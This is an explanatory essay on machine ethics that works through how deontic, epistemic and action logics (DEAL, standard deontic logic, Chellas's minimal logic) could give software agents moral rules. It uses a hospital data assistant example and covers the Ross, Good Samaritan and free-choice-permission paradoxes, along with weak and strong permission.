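# Moral theory, modal logic and multi-agent systems: giving artificial agents rules they can reason about

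## What it takes to give a software agent moral rules

Machine ethics is a field of philosophy and computer science that studies how to make machines behave in morally acceptable ways. Some researchers in the field write moral rules in modal logic and build software agents that consult those rules when deciding what to do. Modal logic extends ordinary logic so that it can express that something ought to be so, that somebody believes it, or that somebody brought it about. Software agents are programs that choose their own actions in pursuit of goals, usually alongside other such programs.

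Vincent Wiegel and Jan van den Berg (2009) set out the programme in *Combining Moral Theory, Modal Logic and MAS to Create Well-Behaving Artificial Agents*, where MAS stands for multi-agent systems. They start from the limits on what designers can settle in advance. The builder of a ticket machine can plan for every situation the machine will meet, but an agent that handles somebody's money or medical files will run into cases that nobody listed. At least some of the moral constraints on such an agent therefore have to work at run time, with the agent itself establishing whether the act it is considering falls under a rule.

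Wiegel's 2007 doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *SophoLab*, distinguishes two kinds of agent, using terms from the philosopher James Moor. An implicit ethical agent is built so that it cannot break certain moral rules, and it does no moral reasoning. An explicit ethical agent makes moral judgements and can give some account of how it reached them. Dennis and Slavkovik (2018), drawing on earlier work by Dyrkolbotn and colleagues, prefer the implicit design where it is available, because engineers can evaluate its moral choices while building it. They regard explicit moral reasoning as the only option where the setting is unpredictable or too complex. Wiegel expected the problem to grow, arguing that the more freely software acts on people's behalf, the more they need to be sure that it will behave as they expect.

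### The hospital data assistant

In Wiegel and van den Berg's small example, a software assistant looks after patient data in a hospital under three rules. It must inform the patient's general practitioner (GP), it must not give private data to the patient's insurer, and it must not lie.

These rules differ in structure. An assistant that does nothing breaks the duty to inform but keeps both prohibitions. The ban on disclosure applies to only one recipient, the insurer, so the assistant must send a diagnosis to the GP but must not send it to the insurer. Marking each file "secret" or "open" therefore doesn't work, because the assistant has to track who will learn what. The ban on lying covers every recipient, and it depends on the assistant's beliefs, because an honest mistake is not a lie.

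Suppose the insurer asks whether a patient has a heart condition, and she has. Answering "yes" breaks the ban on disclosure, and answering "no" breaks the ban on lying. Declining to answer breaks neither, so the rules are consistent here, though if the assistant declines only when there is something to hide, the insurer will soon work out what a refusal means. Now suppose the patient's GP also works two days a week as the insurer's medical adviser. The duty to inform then requires a letter that the ban on disclosure forbids. A designer who had not thought of part-time advisers would have left no instruction for this, and run-time reasoning is meant for such cases.

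### Starting from duties

Moral philosophers usually sort theories of right action into three families. Consequentialists judge an act by its results. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, add up the benefit or harm to everyone affected and favor the act with the best total. Deontologists hold that duties require or forbid certain acts whatever the results, so a lie can be wrong even when it would do some good. Virtue ethicists start from character, asking what an honest or prudent person would do, and treat lists of rules as secondary at best.

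To decide whether to answer the insurer's question, a consequentialist assistant would have to estimate how disclosure would affect the premium, the treatment, and other patients' willingness to confide in their doctors. A deontological assistant would check whether a duty forbids answering. An assistant built on virtue ethics would need a model of how a discreet and honest clerk behaves.

Wiegel and van den Berg begin with deontology for pragmatic reasons. The agent does not have to estimate outcomes, and a prohibition makes it easy to exclude a whole class of actions. These reasons do not settle which moral theory is correct, and Wiegel and van den Berg do not claim that an agent built this way would match human moral reasoning.

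### Agents that hold beliefs and make plans

Wiegel uses the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge's definition of "agent". An agent operates in an environment, has its own goals and beliefs, takes the initiative in pursuing those goals, reacts to events, and cooperates or negotiates with other agents. A script that forwards every file to a fixed address is not an agent by this definition, but the hospital assistant is one if it responds when a test result comes in, looks for a GP's missing address without being prompted, and can agree on a form with another hospital's system.

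A multi-agent system is a collection of such agents that can interact, for instance the assistant, a billing agent, the insurer's claims agent and an agent at the GP's practice. Interaction complicates the rules. If the assistant passes a diagnosis to the billing agent and the billing agent passes it on, the insurer gets private data that the assistant never sent it.

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model sets out an agent's internal organisation. The philosopher Michael Bratman developed it in 1987 as an account of human planning, and according to *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties* it has become a standard for designing multi-agent systems. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, for example that this patient's GP is Dr Jansen. Desires are the states it wants to reach, such as Dr Jansen being up to date. Intentions are the plans it has committed to, such as sending the discharge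 letter tonight. Commitment matters because an agent has limited time. Once the assistant has decided to send the letter, it does not reconsider each time another message arrives.

This model does not separate what an agent wants from what it ought to do. Wiegel finds that, for moral purposes, it also needs a way to express obligation and a way to express action. A programmer could store "inform the GP" as one more desire, but it would compete with the desire to clear the queue by five o'clock. Wiegel's own software works in a similar way. It treats norms as roughly on a par with desires, and uses a ranking of plans, or a further layer of reasoning about plans, to determine which takes priority.

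### Operators, possible worlds and DEAL

A modal operator is a symbol placed before a sentence to show how that sentence holds. If A stands for "John stops for the red light", then OA means that it is obligatory that John stops, and B_a A means that agent a believes he does. Ordinary propositional logic cannot handle such expressions, because in that logic the truth of a compound sentence depends only on the truth of its parts. The assistant may believe that a patient is allergic to penicillin whether or not she is.

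Logicians interpret these operators with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. "The agent believes A" is true when A holds in every world that fits the agent's information. For example, an assistant's records might give a patient's blood group as AB and contain nothing about allergies. Her blood group is AB in every world that fits those records, so the assistant believes that it is AB. She is allergic in some of those worlds and not in others, so the assistant believes neither that she is allergic nor that she is not. Other operators are interpreted the same way, but with different worlds. For obligation, the relevant worlds are those in which everything is as it should be.

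The hospital rules need several operators at once, and DEAL, short for deontic epistemic action logic, supplies them ("deontic" means having to do with duty, "epistemic" with knowledge). The philosophers van den Hoven and Lokhorst (2002) developed it in *Deontic logic and computer-supported computer ethics*. They looked for what moral disputes about information technology have in common, considering intellectual property, privacy, equal access to information, and responsibility for what other people know. Each dispute involved claims about what someone may or must do to affect what someone gets to know. Their privacy principle, for example, is that if Peter lacks some information about John, he may not acquire it without John's consent, and if he has it, he may not process it or pass it on without that consent.

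Three sorts of operator cover such claims: O for obligation (with permission and prohibition defined from it), K and B for knowledge and belief, and STIT, "sees to it that", for action. Let a be the assistant, g the GP, and D the sentence "the patient has diabetes". The duty to inform becomes

O([a STIT: K_g D])

or, in words, it is obligatory that the assistant sees to it that the GP knows that the patient has diabetes. Each operator earns its place. Without O, the formula merely reports what the assistant does. Without STIT, it says that the GP ought to know, and leaves nobody answerable if he doesn't. Without K, it obliges the assistant to see to it that the patient has diabetes. The choice of K over B matters as well, since in the usual logic of knowledge one can know only what is true, and a letter with the wrong diagnosis would not discharge the duty.

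In 2002 DEAL was more a vocabulary than a finished logic. Each family of operators had its own established axioms, but the combinations were less well understood. Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu had worked out STIT together with obligation in a 2001 book. As van den Hoven and Lokhorst point out, they only hinted at STIT together with knowledge and did not consider all three together. That leaves open questions such as whether an agent with a duty to inform someone of D must itself know D. Wiegel reasonably assumes so, but the assumption comes from thinking about informing and does not follow from the separate axioms.

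### What ran on a computer

Wiegel and van den Berg's 2009 paper contains informal logic and pseudo-code (program outlines for human readers) but reports no experiment. Wiegel's thesis had earlier presented software that ran, a "laboratory for philosophy" called SophoLab.

Wiegel first modelled the behaviour he wanted in DEAL and BDI terms, then designed the software, and finally coded it in JACK, a commercial Java-based toolkit for BDI agents. JACK could not read modal formulas and no compiler for them existed, so he translated them by hand. He also had a theoretical reason for doing so, since computer scientists suspect that no fast general method exists for checking whether a formula is valid in the common modal logics of knowledge. Van den Hoven and Lokhorst had hoped that automatic theorem provers would get far enough for practical purposes. Wiegel sided instead with the computer scientist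 Joseph Halpern, who thinks logic is useful to the people who design robots but doubts that the robots themselves need it. Wiegel defended, along with his thesis, the proposition that combined modal logics are excellent for modelling moral behaviour but "of little use in implementing the required moral behaviour".

A SophoLab agent looks up stored beliefs in tables and selects among plans written by a programmer who had the formulas at hand, rather than deriving theorems about its duties. Whether that counts as reasoning with moral rules depends on how strictly one defines "reasoning".

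The life insurance experiment is the closest of the thesis's three to the hospital case. An applicant's data pass between five roles, including an administrative employee, a medical underwriter and the applicant's own physician, and a table specifies what each role may or must do with the data. Wiegel added the idea of "spheres" from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, under which information given for one purpose may not be freely used for another. He also made the information itself an agent with the goal of guarding its own integrity and controlling its spread. The system worked, and individual plans stayed simple, with conditions of usually one to four logical variables. But the web of plans and events linking the agents soon became hard to oversee, even with software support, and making information an agent required extra communication and processing time. Wiegel does not report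 how many leaks the system prevented or compare it with one that lacked the moral rules, so the experiment is evidence that such rules can be coded, but not yet that they protect anyone.

Another experiment tested a claim by the economist John Harsanyi about two sorts of utilitarian. Act utilitarians choose the best act given what everyone else does, and rule utilitarians follow the rule that would be best if all of them followed it. Harsanyi imagined 1,000 voters in favour of a measure and 800 against, with voting a minor nuisance. If the supporters are act utilitarians, each reckons that a single vote is unlikely to be decisive, so they stay at home and lose. Wiegel could not program this as it stood, because Harsanyi never explains how the voters learn what the others intend. He let them ask one another in random groups, with a small penalty for asking. Under Harsanyi's strict rule the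 act utilitarians never won, even with a majority. Once they allowed for misjudging the turnout by about 3.5 votes, they won almost every time they had the majority. In one configuration, 48 of the 80 agents were act utilitarians using a more flexible voting rule. They averaged 243 points over six votes, compared with a maximum of 240 for rule utilitarians, because some act utilitarians skipped votes that were already safe. The runs were small and Wiegel calls his conclusions tentative. They also bear little on DEAL, since these agents, built on an earlier version of the software, weigh pay-offs rather than obligations.

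The remaining experiment, on commands of the form "thou shalt not", matters most for the plan of starting from duties. Wiegel tried to build an agent that knows how not to do something. No programmer can list the endless ways to kill, but they all have the same result, a person whose heart has stopped. He concluded that such commands define classes of acts by their outcomes, even though they appear to be about the acts themselves. An agent that obeys them has to foresee the results of its plans, and designers can build in only some of that foresight.

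This removes much of the convenience that Wiegel and van den Berg would claim for deontology two years later. Excluding a class of actions is easy once the agent can tell which actions belong to it, but to tell, the agent may have to estimate outcomes, which deontology was supposed to make unnecessary. The rule "Do not give private data to the insurer" covers a letter, a phone call, and a copy to a billing agent that forwards its mail to the insurer. A designer can list these routes in a hospital with a few known channels, and Wiegel limits his optimism to small domains of that kind. He wrote in 2007 that a complete explicit ethical agent "still has to be built".

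## Obligation as a modal operator

Standard deontic logic, or SDL, makes exact the rough reading of the operator O used so far, on which something is obligatory if it holds in every world where things are as they should be. It goes back to the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, who built on a likeness medieval logicians had seen between "obligatory" and "necessary", and between "permitted" and "possible". In *Deontic Logic*, von Wright (1951) applied "obligatory" and "permitted" to acts. Smoking in a smoking compartment, for instance, is morally indifferent, because passengers may smoke and may also not smoke. Later logicians mostly put O in front of sentences instead, which makes it an ordinary modal operator. In *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) count this as an advantage, since one can then add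 operators for belief, time or action without building a new logic.

### The definition

The language has sentence letters (p, q and so on), the usual connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if-then), and the operator O, which can stand before any sentence. Fp ("p is forbidden") is short for O¬p, and Pp ("p is permitted") is short for ¬O¬p.

A model consists of a set of worlds, a list of which sentence letters are true at which world, and a relation R that links each world to its ideal alternatives. R must be serial, which means that every world has at least one ideal alternative. The truth condition for O is then:

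Op is true at a world w if and only if p is true at every ideal alternative of w.

The proof system takes all the tautologies of propositional logic, the rule that p and p → q together yield q (modus ponens), and three additions:

- **K:** O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
- **D:** Op → ¬O¬p
- **Necessitation:** if p is a theorem, so is Op

K holds because q is true at any world, ideal or not, where p → q and p are both true. D depends on seriality, which guarantees at least one ideal alternative, so p and ¬p cannot both be true at all of them. Without seriality, a world might have no ideal alternatives, and every sentence would then be obligatory there because no ideal alternative could make it false. Necessitation makes every theorem obligatory, including "the insurer gets the file or does not get it", which is odd but harmless because nobody can fail to comply. The rule applies only to theorems. A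 programmer who applied it to stored facts would turn every entry in the patient's file into a duty.

### Four worlds in the hospital

Three sentences about the hospital assistant and four worlds are enough to show how the definition works. The sentences are g, "the GP gets the diagnosis"; i, "the insurer gets the diagnosis"; and e, "the letter goes by e-mail".

| World | g (GP gets it) | i (insurer gets it) | e (by e-mail) |
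|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | true | false | true |
| w2 | true | false | false |
| w3 | false | false | false |
| w4 | true | true | true |

Let w1 and w2 be the ideal alternatives of all four worlds, including themselves. In w3 the assistant has sent nothing. To find its duties there, look only at w1 and w2:

- Og is true, because g is true at both.
- O¬i is true, because i is false at both.
- Oe is false, because e is false at w2. O¬e is false as well, because e is true at w1. The assistant may choose between e-mail and post.

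The same duties hold at all four worlds because these worlds share their ideal alternatives, and only the assistant's compliance varies. At w3 the assistant has failed to inform the GP, and at w4 it has informed the GP but leaked the diagnosis.

The hard moral decision was choosing w1 and w2 as the ideal worlds. Somebody had to make it before applying SDL, which only determines what else must be obligatory given that choice.

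At w3, Og is true and g is false, so Op does not imply p. The inference from "necessarily p" to p is normally valid, and Ernst Mally's logic of 1926 allowed the same inference for duties, since it contained the principle that whatever is obligatory is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*, Mally accepted this principle reluctantly, because it followed from premises that seemed faultless to him. An assistant using it could never record a failure, because on finding the letter unsent it would have to conclude that it had never had a duty to send it. In SDL, the assistant can store the violation as Og ∧ ¬g and raise an alarm. Von Wright was slow to allow such formulas. His later paper *Deontic Logics* still leaves out "mixed" expressions that join a fact to a duty, though he notes that the restriction can be dropped.

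This model doesn't let the assistant compare w3 and w4, because it classifies both only as not ideal. As Pigozzi and van der Torre point out, many situations call for a trade-off between violations, and two categories are too few for that. The model also doesn't determine what the assistant should do once it is in w3. A well-known puzzle by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm about duties after a violation starts from this problem.

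### Three awkward derivations

K and necessitation together yield a rule known as inheritance, under which whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory. If p → q is a theorem, then O(p → q) is a theorem by necessitation, and Op → Oq follows by K. The rule sounds reasonable, because if the assistant must send the letter and the allergy list, then surely it must send the letter.

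The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross identified the problem in 1941, before SDL existed. Let m be "the letter is in the post" and b be "the letter is burnt".

1. m → (m ∨ b) (tautology)
2. O(m → (m ∨ b)) (necessitation, from 1)
3. Om → O(m ∨ b) (K, from 2)
4. Om (the duty we started with)
5. O(m ∨ b) (from 3 and 4)

So anyone who ought to mail the letter also ought to mail it or burn it. Burning it would fulfil the second duty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) imagines someone who burned the letter pleading that he at least did one thing right.

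The Good Samaritan paradox, which the logician Arthur Prior published in 1958, applies the rule to "and" instead of "or". Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed. If h is "Jones helps Smith" and r is "Smith has been robbed", the duty can be written as O(h ∧ r).

1. (h ∧ r) → r (tautology)
2. O((h ∧ r) → r) (necessitation, from 1)
3. O(h ∧ r) → Or (K, from 2)
4. O(h ∧ r) (the duty to help)
5. Or (from 3 and 4)

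Line 5 means that it is obligatory that Smith has been robbed. If the rule book also bans robbery, O¬r, then line 5 contradicts the ban under axiom D. A sensible hospital rule can lead to the same result. If the rule that the assistant must notify patients whose data have leaked is written as O(notified ∧ leaked), it implies that the data ought to leak.

The earlier case of the GP who also works as the insurer's medical adviser involves conflicting duties. Let t be "the letter goes to Dr Jansen". One rule requires t and another forbids it. Let q be any sentence, such as "the assistant deletes the patient's file".

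1. Ot (duty to inform)
2. O¬t (ban on disclosure)
3. ¬t → (t → q) (tautology)
4. O(¬t → (t → q)) (necessitation, from 3)
5. O¬t → O(t → q) (K, from 4)
6. O(t → q) (from 2 and 5)
7. Ot → Oq (K, from 6)
8. Oq (from 1 and 7)

A conflict over one letter has made everything obligatory, including deleting the file. Logicians call this deontic explosion. The derivation does not use D, and adding D does not help. By D, Ot implies ¬O¬t, which contradicts line 2, so SDL has no model in which both duties hold. This amounts to assuming that genuine conflicts never occur. A program that has both rules in memory anyway is then reasoning from a contradiction, from which every sentence follows in classical logic, so the assistant could "prove" that the patient has no allergies.

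### The defence, and an agent that takes it at its word

The standard defence of SDL is that Ross's result only looks bad because of how people use "or" in natural language, and Pigozzi and van der Torre report that logicians typically take this view. Someone who says "mail it or burn it" normally means that either will do, but the symbol ∨ does not imply this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Héctor-Neri Castañeda for the related point that nobody who knew that John ought to mail the letter would bother to say merely that he ought to mail or burn it. The weaker statement is true but misleading, much as it would be misleading to say "I own at least one shoe".

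Ordinary "ought" is similarly confusing because it tends to sound like an instruction, whereas Op in SDL means only that p is true at every ideal world. If the letter is posted at all of those worlds, then "posted or burnt" is also true at all of them.

In *Alf Ross igen*, Danielsson (2008) is suspicious of how hard many logicians have worked to show that something so strange is not strange at all. He observes that not much remains of von Wright's 1951 logic without inheritance, which may explain their efforts.

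Still, the defence is correct as a claim about SDL, where Ob does not follow from O(m ∨ b) and ¬m. If the letter is still on the desk, but is posted and not burnt in every ideal alternative, then O(m ∨ b) is true while m and Ob are both false. Deriving a duty to burn the letter requires an extra principle, which Persson (2008) sets out in *Alf Ross’ paradox* while replying to Danielsson: if you ought to do a or b, and you don't do a, you ought to do b. In *Svar till Danielsson om Alf Ross’ paradox*, Persson (2009) argues that this step is legitimate only if the disjunctive duty is read as giving neither option priority over the other, but both priority over everything else. "Mail it or burn it" plainly does not mean that when it is derived from "mail it".

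A person sees this easily, but whether a program acts accordingly depends on how it uses the obligations it derives. Suppose the assistant checks every candidate act against all its obligations and rejects any act that breaks one. It will reject burning the letter, because that breaks Om. The derived duty O(m ∨ b) adds no further constraint, because mailing the letter also fulfils it. The defence therefore works for this kind of agent.

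Other designs are less safe. An agent that takes obligations off a queue one at a time may pick O(m ∨ b), look for the easiest way to satisfy it, and burn the letter. An agent that scores acts by the number of duties they fulfil is worse, because infinitely many derived duties include burning the letter as an option. An assistant might also find that it cannot mail the letter tonight and drop Om from its list as unachievable, but keep the O(m ∨ b) it derived earlier. Burning the letter would then be the only way left to comply, so the assistant would be following Persson's extra principle even though nobody meant to program it.

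The agent could fix this by deleting a derived duty together with the duty it came from. That requires a record of which duties somebody actually laid down, which SDL does not provide. Pigozzi and van der Torre think perhaps the most striking feature of SDL is that it represents obligations and permissions but not the norms they come from.

Checking every act against the whole list does not solve the Good Samaritan problem, because the bad duty is itself on the list. Defenders usually attribute the problem to a faulty translation. Castañeda and James Tomberlin, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, hold that the duty to help is really conditional: if Smith has been robbed, Jones ought to help him. This keeps the robbery outside the scope of O. *Arguing from Facts to Duties and Conversely* (2002) traces the problem to the ideal worlds themselves. Many duties arise from facts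 that an ideal world would not contain, often from somebody's earlier breach of duty, so ideal worlds are a poor place to look for them.

If the translation is at fault, then whoever writes the rules must keep mere circumstances out of the scope of O, which is difficult. For example, the duty to inform in DEAL is O([a STIT: K_g D]), where D is "the patient has diabetes". If the assistant sees to it that the GP knows D, then the GP knows D, and so D is true. It follows by inheritance that the patient ought to have diabetes. Wiegel's agents would avoid this problem only because they derive nothing from formulas.

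The appeal to ordinary language does not help much with conflicting duties, because people do make incompatible promises and understand what they have done. The better reply is that SDL concerns only what one ought to do all things considered. In that sense, someone with a lunch appointment and a choking child has one duty, to get the child to hospital. This may be right, but then something else, such as a ranking of the rules, has to settle every conflict before SDL can be used.

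### Letting duties conflict

Brian Chellas's minimal deontic logic lets both duties stand. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, take it as the starting point for their own system and give a compact definition. In place of a single set of ideal worlds, each world w has a collection N(w) of sets of worlds, its "neighbourhoods". One can think of each neighbourhood as the worlds that satisfy one particular demand. The truth condition becomes:

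Op is true at w if and only if the set of all worlds where p is true belongs to N(w).

Chellas adds two requirements. The empty set is never in N(w), so no contradiction is obligatory. And if a set is in N(w), so is every superset of it.

Dr Jansen's letter illustrates the gain. Suppose there are four worlds. The letter goes to him (t) in a and b but not in c and d, and the assistant deletes the file (q) in a and c only. Let the neighbourhoods be {a, b}, {c, d} and every set that contains one of these. Ot is true because t holds in exactly a and b, and O¬t is true because ¬t holds in exactly c and d. O(t ∧ ¬t) is false because no world satisfies t ∧ ¬t and the empty set is not a neighbourhood. Oq is also false, because q holds in exactly a and c, and {a, c} contains neither {a, b} nor {c, d}. The conflict over the letter therefore does not make deleting the file obligatory. In the earlier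 proof, O(t → q) on line 6 still follows from O¬t, but line 7 fails because K is no longer valid.

Besides K, the logic loses D, as it must if obligations can conflict. It also loses necessitation, since N(w) may be empty. Losing necessitation is arguably an improvement, because a world can now have no obligations at all, which is impossible in SDL. The most serious loss is aggregation, the step from Op and Oq to O(p ∧ q). The converse step, from O(p ∧ q) to Op and Oq, remains valid.

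When the insurer asks about the patient's heart, the rules forbid both "yes" and "no". In SDL the two prohibitions combine into a duty to give neither answer, and so to decline. In Chellas's logic they stay separate, so the duty to decline does not follow. An assistant that tests each possible reply against each rule will still find that declining breaks neither, but one that acts only on instructions it can derive will have no instruction to decline. Without K, some conclusions also no longer follow from chains of rules. If the assistant must send a discharge letter, and must see to it that any letter it sends includes the allergy list, it can no longer conclude that it must include the list, even though neither rule conflicts with anything.

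That seems a lot to give up to tolerate a conflict over Dr Jansen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more selective repair, adaptive logics, which suspend the principles of SDL only for obligations that actually conflict.

Chellas's logic also leaves the other two paradoxes unresolved. Every superset of a neighbourhood is itself a neighbourhood, so inheritance still holds, and a duty to mail the letter still implies a duty to mail it or burn it. Dropping the requirement on supersets would block Ross's inference, but then a duty to send the letter and the allergy list would no longer imply a duty to send the letter.

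Engesser and Ciabattoni restrict the language instead. In their fragment, O and F may apply to a single sentence letter, or to another such obligation or prohibition, but never to a sentence built with "and" or "or". They take the idea partly from Mīmāṃsā, a Sanskrit school of philosophy in which each command has a single goal. No one can derive O(m ∨ b), because it is not a formula of the language. O(h ∧ r) isn't one either, so a designer could make the robbery obligatory only by writing that obligation separately, and would presumably notice it. They prove that reasoning in this fragment reduces to ordinary propositional logic, because no obligation or prohibition in it follows from a different one. This bears out Danielsson's estimate of how little would remain.

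## Permission and the acts no rule mentions

SDL classifies every act, including acts nobody has thought about. It defines Pp as ¬O¬p, so anything that no obligation rules out is permitted, and it is a theorem that every p is obligatory, forbidden or optional (where "optional" means Pp ∧ P¬p). Actual rule books, however, have gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of whether a website could store people's search data, which may have been legally undecided until a law addressed it. An assistant's behavior in such a gap depends on how its designer defined permission.

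### Weak and strong permission

Von Wright at first took permission to be the absence of a prohibition. He rejected that view in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his 1963 book *Norm and Action*, because nobody can list all possible acts. New kinds of act appear as skills and institutions change, and lawgivers will have no view on many of them. He therefore called an act weakly permitted if it is not forbidden, and strongly permitted if it is not forbidden and also falls under a norm. Roughly, strong permission means that the authority has considered the act and decided to allow it. Von Wright did not count weak permissions as norms.

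In everyday talk, personal permission usually means strong permission. *Permissibility Is the Only Feasible Deontic Primitive* points out that a child can't plausibly claim that somebody has permitted them to smoke just because nobody has forbidden it.

Suppose the hospital starts offering patients a phone app, and the app requests a copy of a discharge letter. No rule mentions apps. An assistant built on weak permission may send the letter because no rule forbids it, while one built on strong permission withholds it because no rule explicitly permits it.

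Weak and strong permissions also differ when the rules change. If the hospital later bans sending letters to outside software, a weak permission to send them disappears, because it was only the absence of that ban. A strong permission remains in the rules and contradicts the ban, so someone has to decide which takes precedence.

Von Wright also distinguished strong permissions by how much they demand of other people. If the hospital merely tolerates a paramedic reading a file, it promises nothing about anyone else's conduct. If it also forbids others to hinder her, she has what he calls a right, but she still can't open the file if she has no password. If it orders somebody to make it possible for her to read the file, she has a claim.

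Since rights and claims reduce to prohibitions and commands, von Wright wondered whether toleration might too, perhaps as a promise not to interfere. He left the question open and kept P as a separate operator. In *Directives and Norms*, Ross (1968) disputed the claim that permission cannot be defined as negated obligation.

### How one permission comes to permit everything

Let e be "the letter goes by e-mail", s "the letter goes by post" and i "the letter goes to the insurer". An administrator tells the assistant that it may e-mail the letter or post it, evidently meaning that either is allowed. In SDL, however, P(e ∨ s) is true if the letter is e-mailed or posted in at least one ideal world. The assistant can therefore conclude that at least one of the two is permitted, but not which one.

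Von Wright noticed the mismatch in 1968. The obvious repair is to add the missing inference as an axiom, known as free choice permission:

P(p ∨ q) → (Pp ∧ Pq)

Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, give a four-line proof of what then goes wrong. With the hospital's letters, it runs:

1. e → (e ∨ i) (tautology)
2. Pe → P(e ∨ i) (inheritance for P, from 1)
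3. P(e ∨ i) → (Pe ∧ Pi) (free choice)
4. Pe → Pi (from 2 and 3)

Line 2 holds because any ideal world where the letter is e-mailed is also one where it is e-mailed or sent to the insurer. Since i could be any sentence, permission to e-mail one letter implies permission to do anything.

In SDL the result is a contradiction. Necessitation makes tautologies obligatory and axiom D makes them permitted, so every sentence would be permitted, even a contradiction. But permitting a contradiction means denying that its negation, a tautology, is obligatory. Using Chellas's minimal logic instead doesn't help much, because it keeps inheritance, and one true permission is then enough to start the proof.

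### The main replies

*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) notes that logicians and linguists still have not agreed on a treatment, nearly sixty years after von Wright's remark.

One group keeps SDL as it is and explains free choice as something listeners infer about speakers. *A pragmatic solution for the paradox of free choice permission* (Schulz, 2005) assumes that the speaker follows certain of Paul Grice's maxims of cooperative conversation and that she knows what the rules are. The listener can then reason, roughly, that she would have mentioned a ban on e-mail if she knew of one, that she would know of one if it existed, and so that e-mail is allowed. The step from Pe to P(e ∨ i) causes no trouble, because nobody has told the listener "e-mail it or send it to the insurer".

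Negated sentences support this view. "You may not have the cake or the ice cream" rules out both. If "you may have the cake or the ice cream" meant that each is allowed, its denial would mean only that at least one is not allowed.

Others change the meaning of "or". Aloni's *Logic and conversation* (2022) develops a logic in which a sentence is true or false of a set of possibilities, and "p or q" requires the set to divide into a part where p holds and a part where q holds. Classical logic lets one part be empty, which is why e implies e ∨ i. *Teams, Truthmakers, Translations* (2026) describes the core idea as a human tendency to avoid such empty parts. If both parts must have members, line 1 of the proof fails, and "you may e-mail it or post it" requires each option to be permitted.

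Governatori and Rotolo object to free choice for a different reason. At a formal dinner, etiquette allows a guest to eat or to talk, but not to talk while eating. Under the unrestricted axiom, a guest who starts eating is both permitted and forbidden to talk. Requiring that neither option is forbidden seems to remove this conflict, but it makes the axiom trivial if P is short for ¬O¬. "Not forbidden" then already means "permitted", so the restricted axiom amounts to the claim that two permitted things are permitted.

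They therefore use two operators, P_w for weak permission and P_s for strong, and in their basic systems inheritance fails for P_s. Two principles replace free choice:

- (P_s(p ∨ q) ∧ O¬p) → P_s q
- (P_s(p ∨ q) ∧ P_w p ∧ P_w q) → (P_s p ∧ P_s q)

The assistant can now use the administrator's instruction. If neither e-mail nor post is forbidden, it has explicit permission for each. If a security rule forbids e-mail, it has explicit permission only for post.

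Governatori and Rotolo point out a remaining problem. If anybody strongly permits a tautology, every weak permission becomes a strong one. This could easily happen in practice, because an administrator might naturally write "you may send the letter or not send it". Translated literally, that sentence would turn everything the hospital had not forbidden into something it had expressly permitted. They suggest an axiom that no tautology is strongly permitted.

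Another approach defines permission by the results of acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which an act is permitted if every way of doing it ends in an acceptable state. This is also called "strong permission", though it differs from von Wright's idea of that name. Free choice then holds without the explosion, because if every way of e-mailing or posting the letter is acceptable, so is every way of e-mailing it. But e-mailing the letter with a copy to the insurer is one way of e-mailing it, so e-mailing it is permitted only if e-mailing it with that copy is permitted too. People ordinarily count an act as allowed even though some ways of doing it would break a rule.

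The pragmatic reply is the easiest for the hospital to use. Whoever enters the administrator's instruction can store Pe and Ps as two separate permissions, so the logic never has to split a disjunction. An assistant that reads instructions in ordinary English would have to do this translation itself.

### Four designs and an unlisted paramedic

Wiegel and van den Berg (2009) consider four ways of storing such rules. The designer first chooses O or P as the primitive, the operator that the stored entries use, and defines the other from it. P is defined as in SDL if O is the primitive, and Op is defined as ¬P¬p if P is.

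The designer then decides what a missing entry means. Closed-world storage treats anything not stored as false, as travellers do when they assume there is no 9.15 train because the timetable doesn't list one. Open-world storage treats a missing entry as unknown, as a doctor should when a patient's file doesn't mention allergies.

Suppose a patient with diabetes collapses in the street and a paramedic asks the assistant about her medical history. The hospital's rules mention the GP and the insurer, but nobody thought of paramedics. Let t be "the assistant tells the paramedic about the diabetes".

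| Design | Missing entry | Conclusion | May it tell her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-world obligation | O¬t | O¬t is false, so Pt | Yes |
| Closed-world permission | Pt | Pt is false, so O¬t | No |
| Open-world obligation | O¬t | none | Unknown |
| Open-world permission | Pt | none | Unknown |

Under closed-world obligation, the assistant is also free to stay silent, because Ot is missing as well. Whether it answers depends on its goals. By the same reasoning, it may also tell the patient's employer or a journalist.

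Closed-world permission can also impose contradictory duties, which is worse than keeping the assistant silent in an emergency. The store contains no permission to refrain from telling the paramedic either, so P¬t is false and t is obligatory. The assistant must therefore both tell her and not tell her. Von Wright had already shown that nobody can close a set of norms by forbidding whatever it does not permit, if this covers both doing and refraining. The hospital would need to store a permission to do or to refrain for every possible act, which requires the inventory that he thought impossible.

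He offered a weaker closing rule that works, under which any act the norms do not permit is forbidden and refraining from it is then permitted. Computer security uses a similar rule called default-deny. Under this rule, the assistant refuses without contradicting itself, but the paramedic has to treat the patient without knowing about her diabetes.

The open-world designs also need an instruction for what to do when the result is "unknown", and the natural one is to ask a person. That person may say that a rule about paramedics exists but nobody loaded it, or that the hospital has never decided. Asking takes time that an ambulance crew may not have. Developers of current AI agents face the same difficulty. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposals and 5 commercial agents. They found that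 users often have to choose between approving actions repeatedly and relying on an opaque automated reviewer, and that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context.

### Are the two open-world designs equivalent?

Wiegel and van den Berg claim that the two designs are equivalent. This is correct for the paramedic, since both designs leave her case unknown. It is also correct in general if the store accepts negated entries, because O¬i and ¬Pi are then two ways of writing the same ban, and anything one store contains can be translated into the other.

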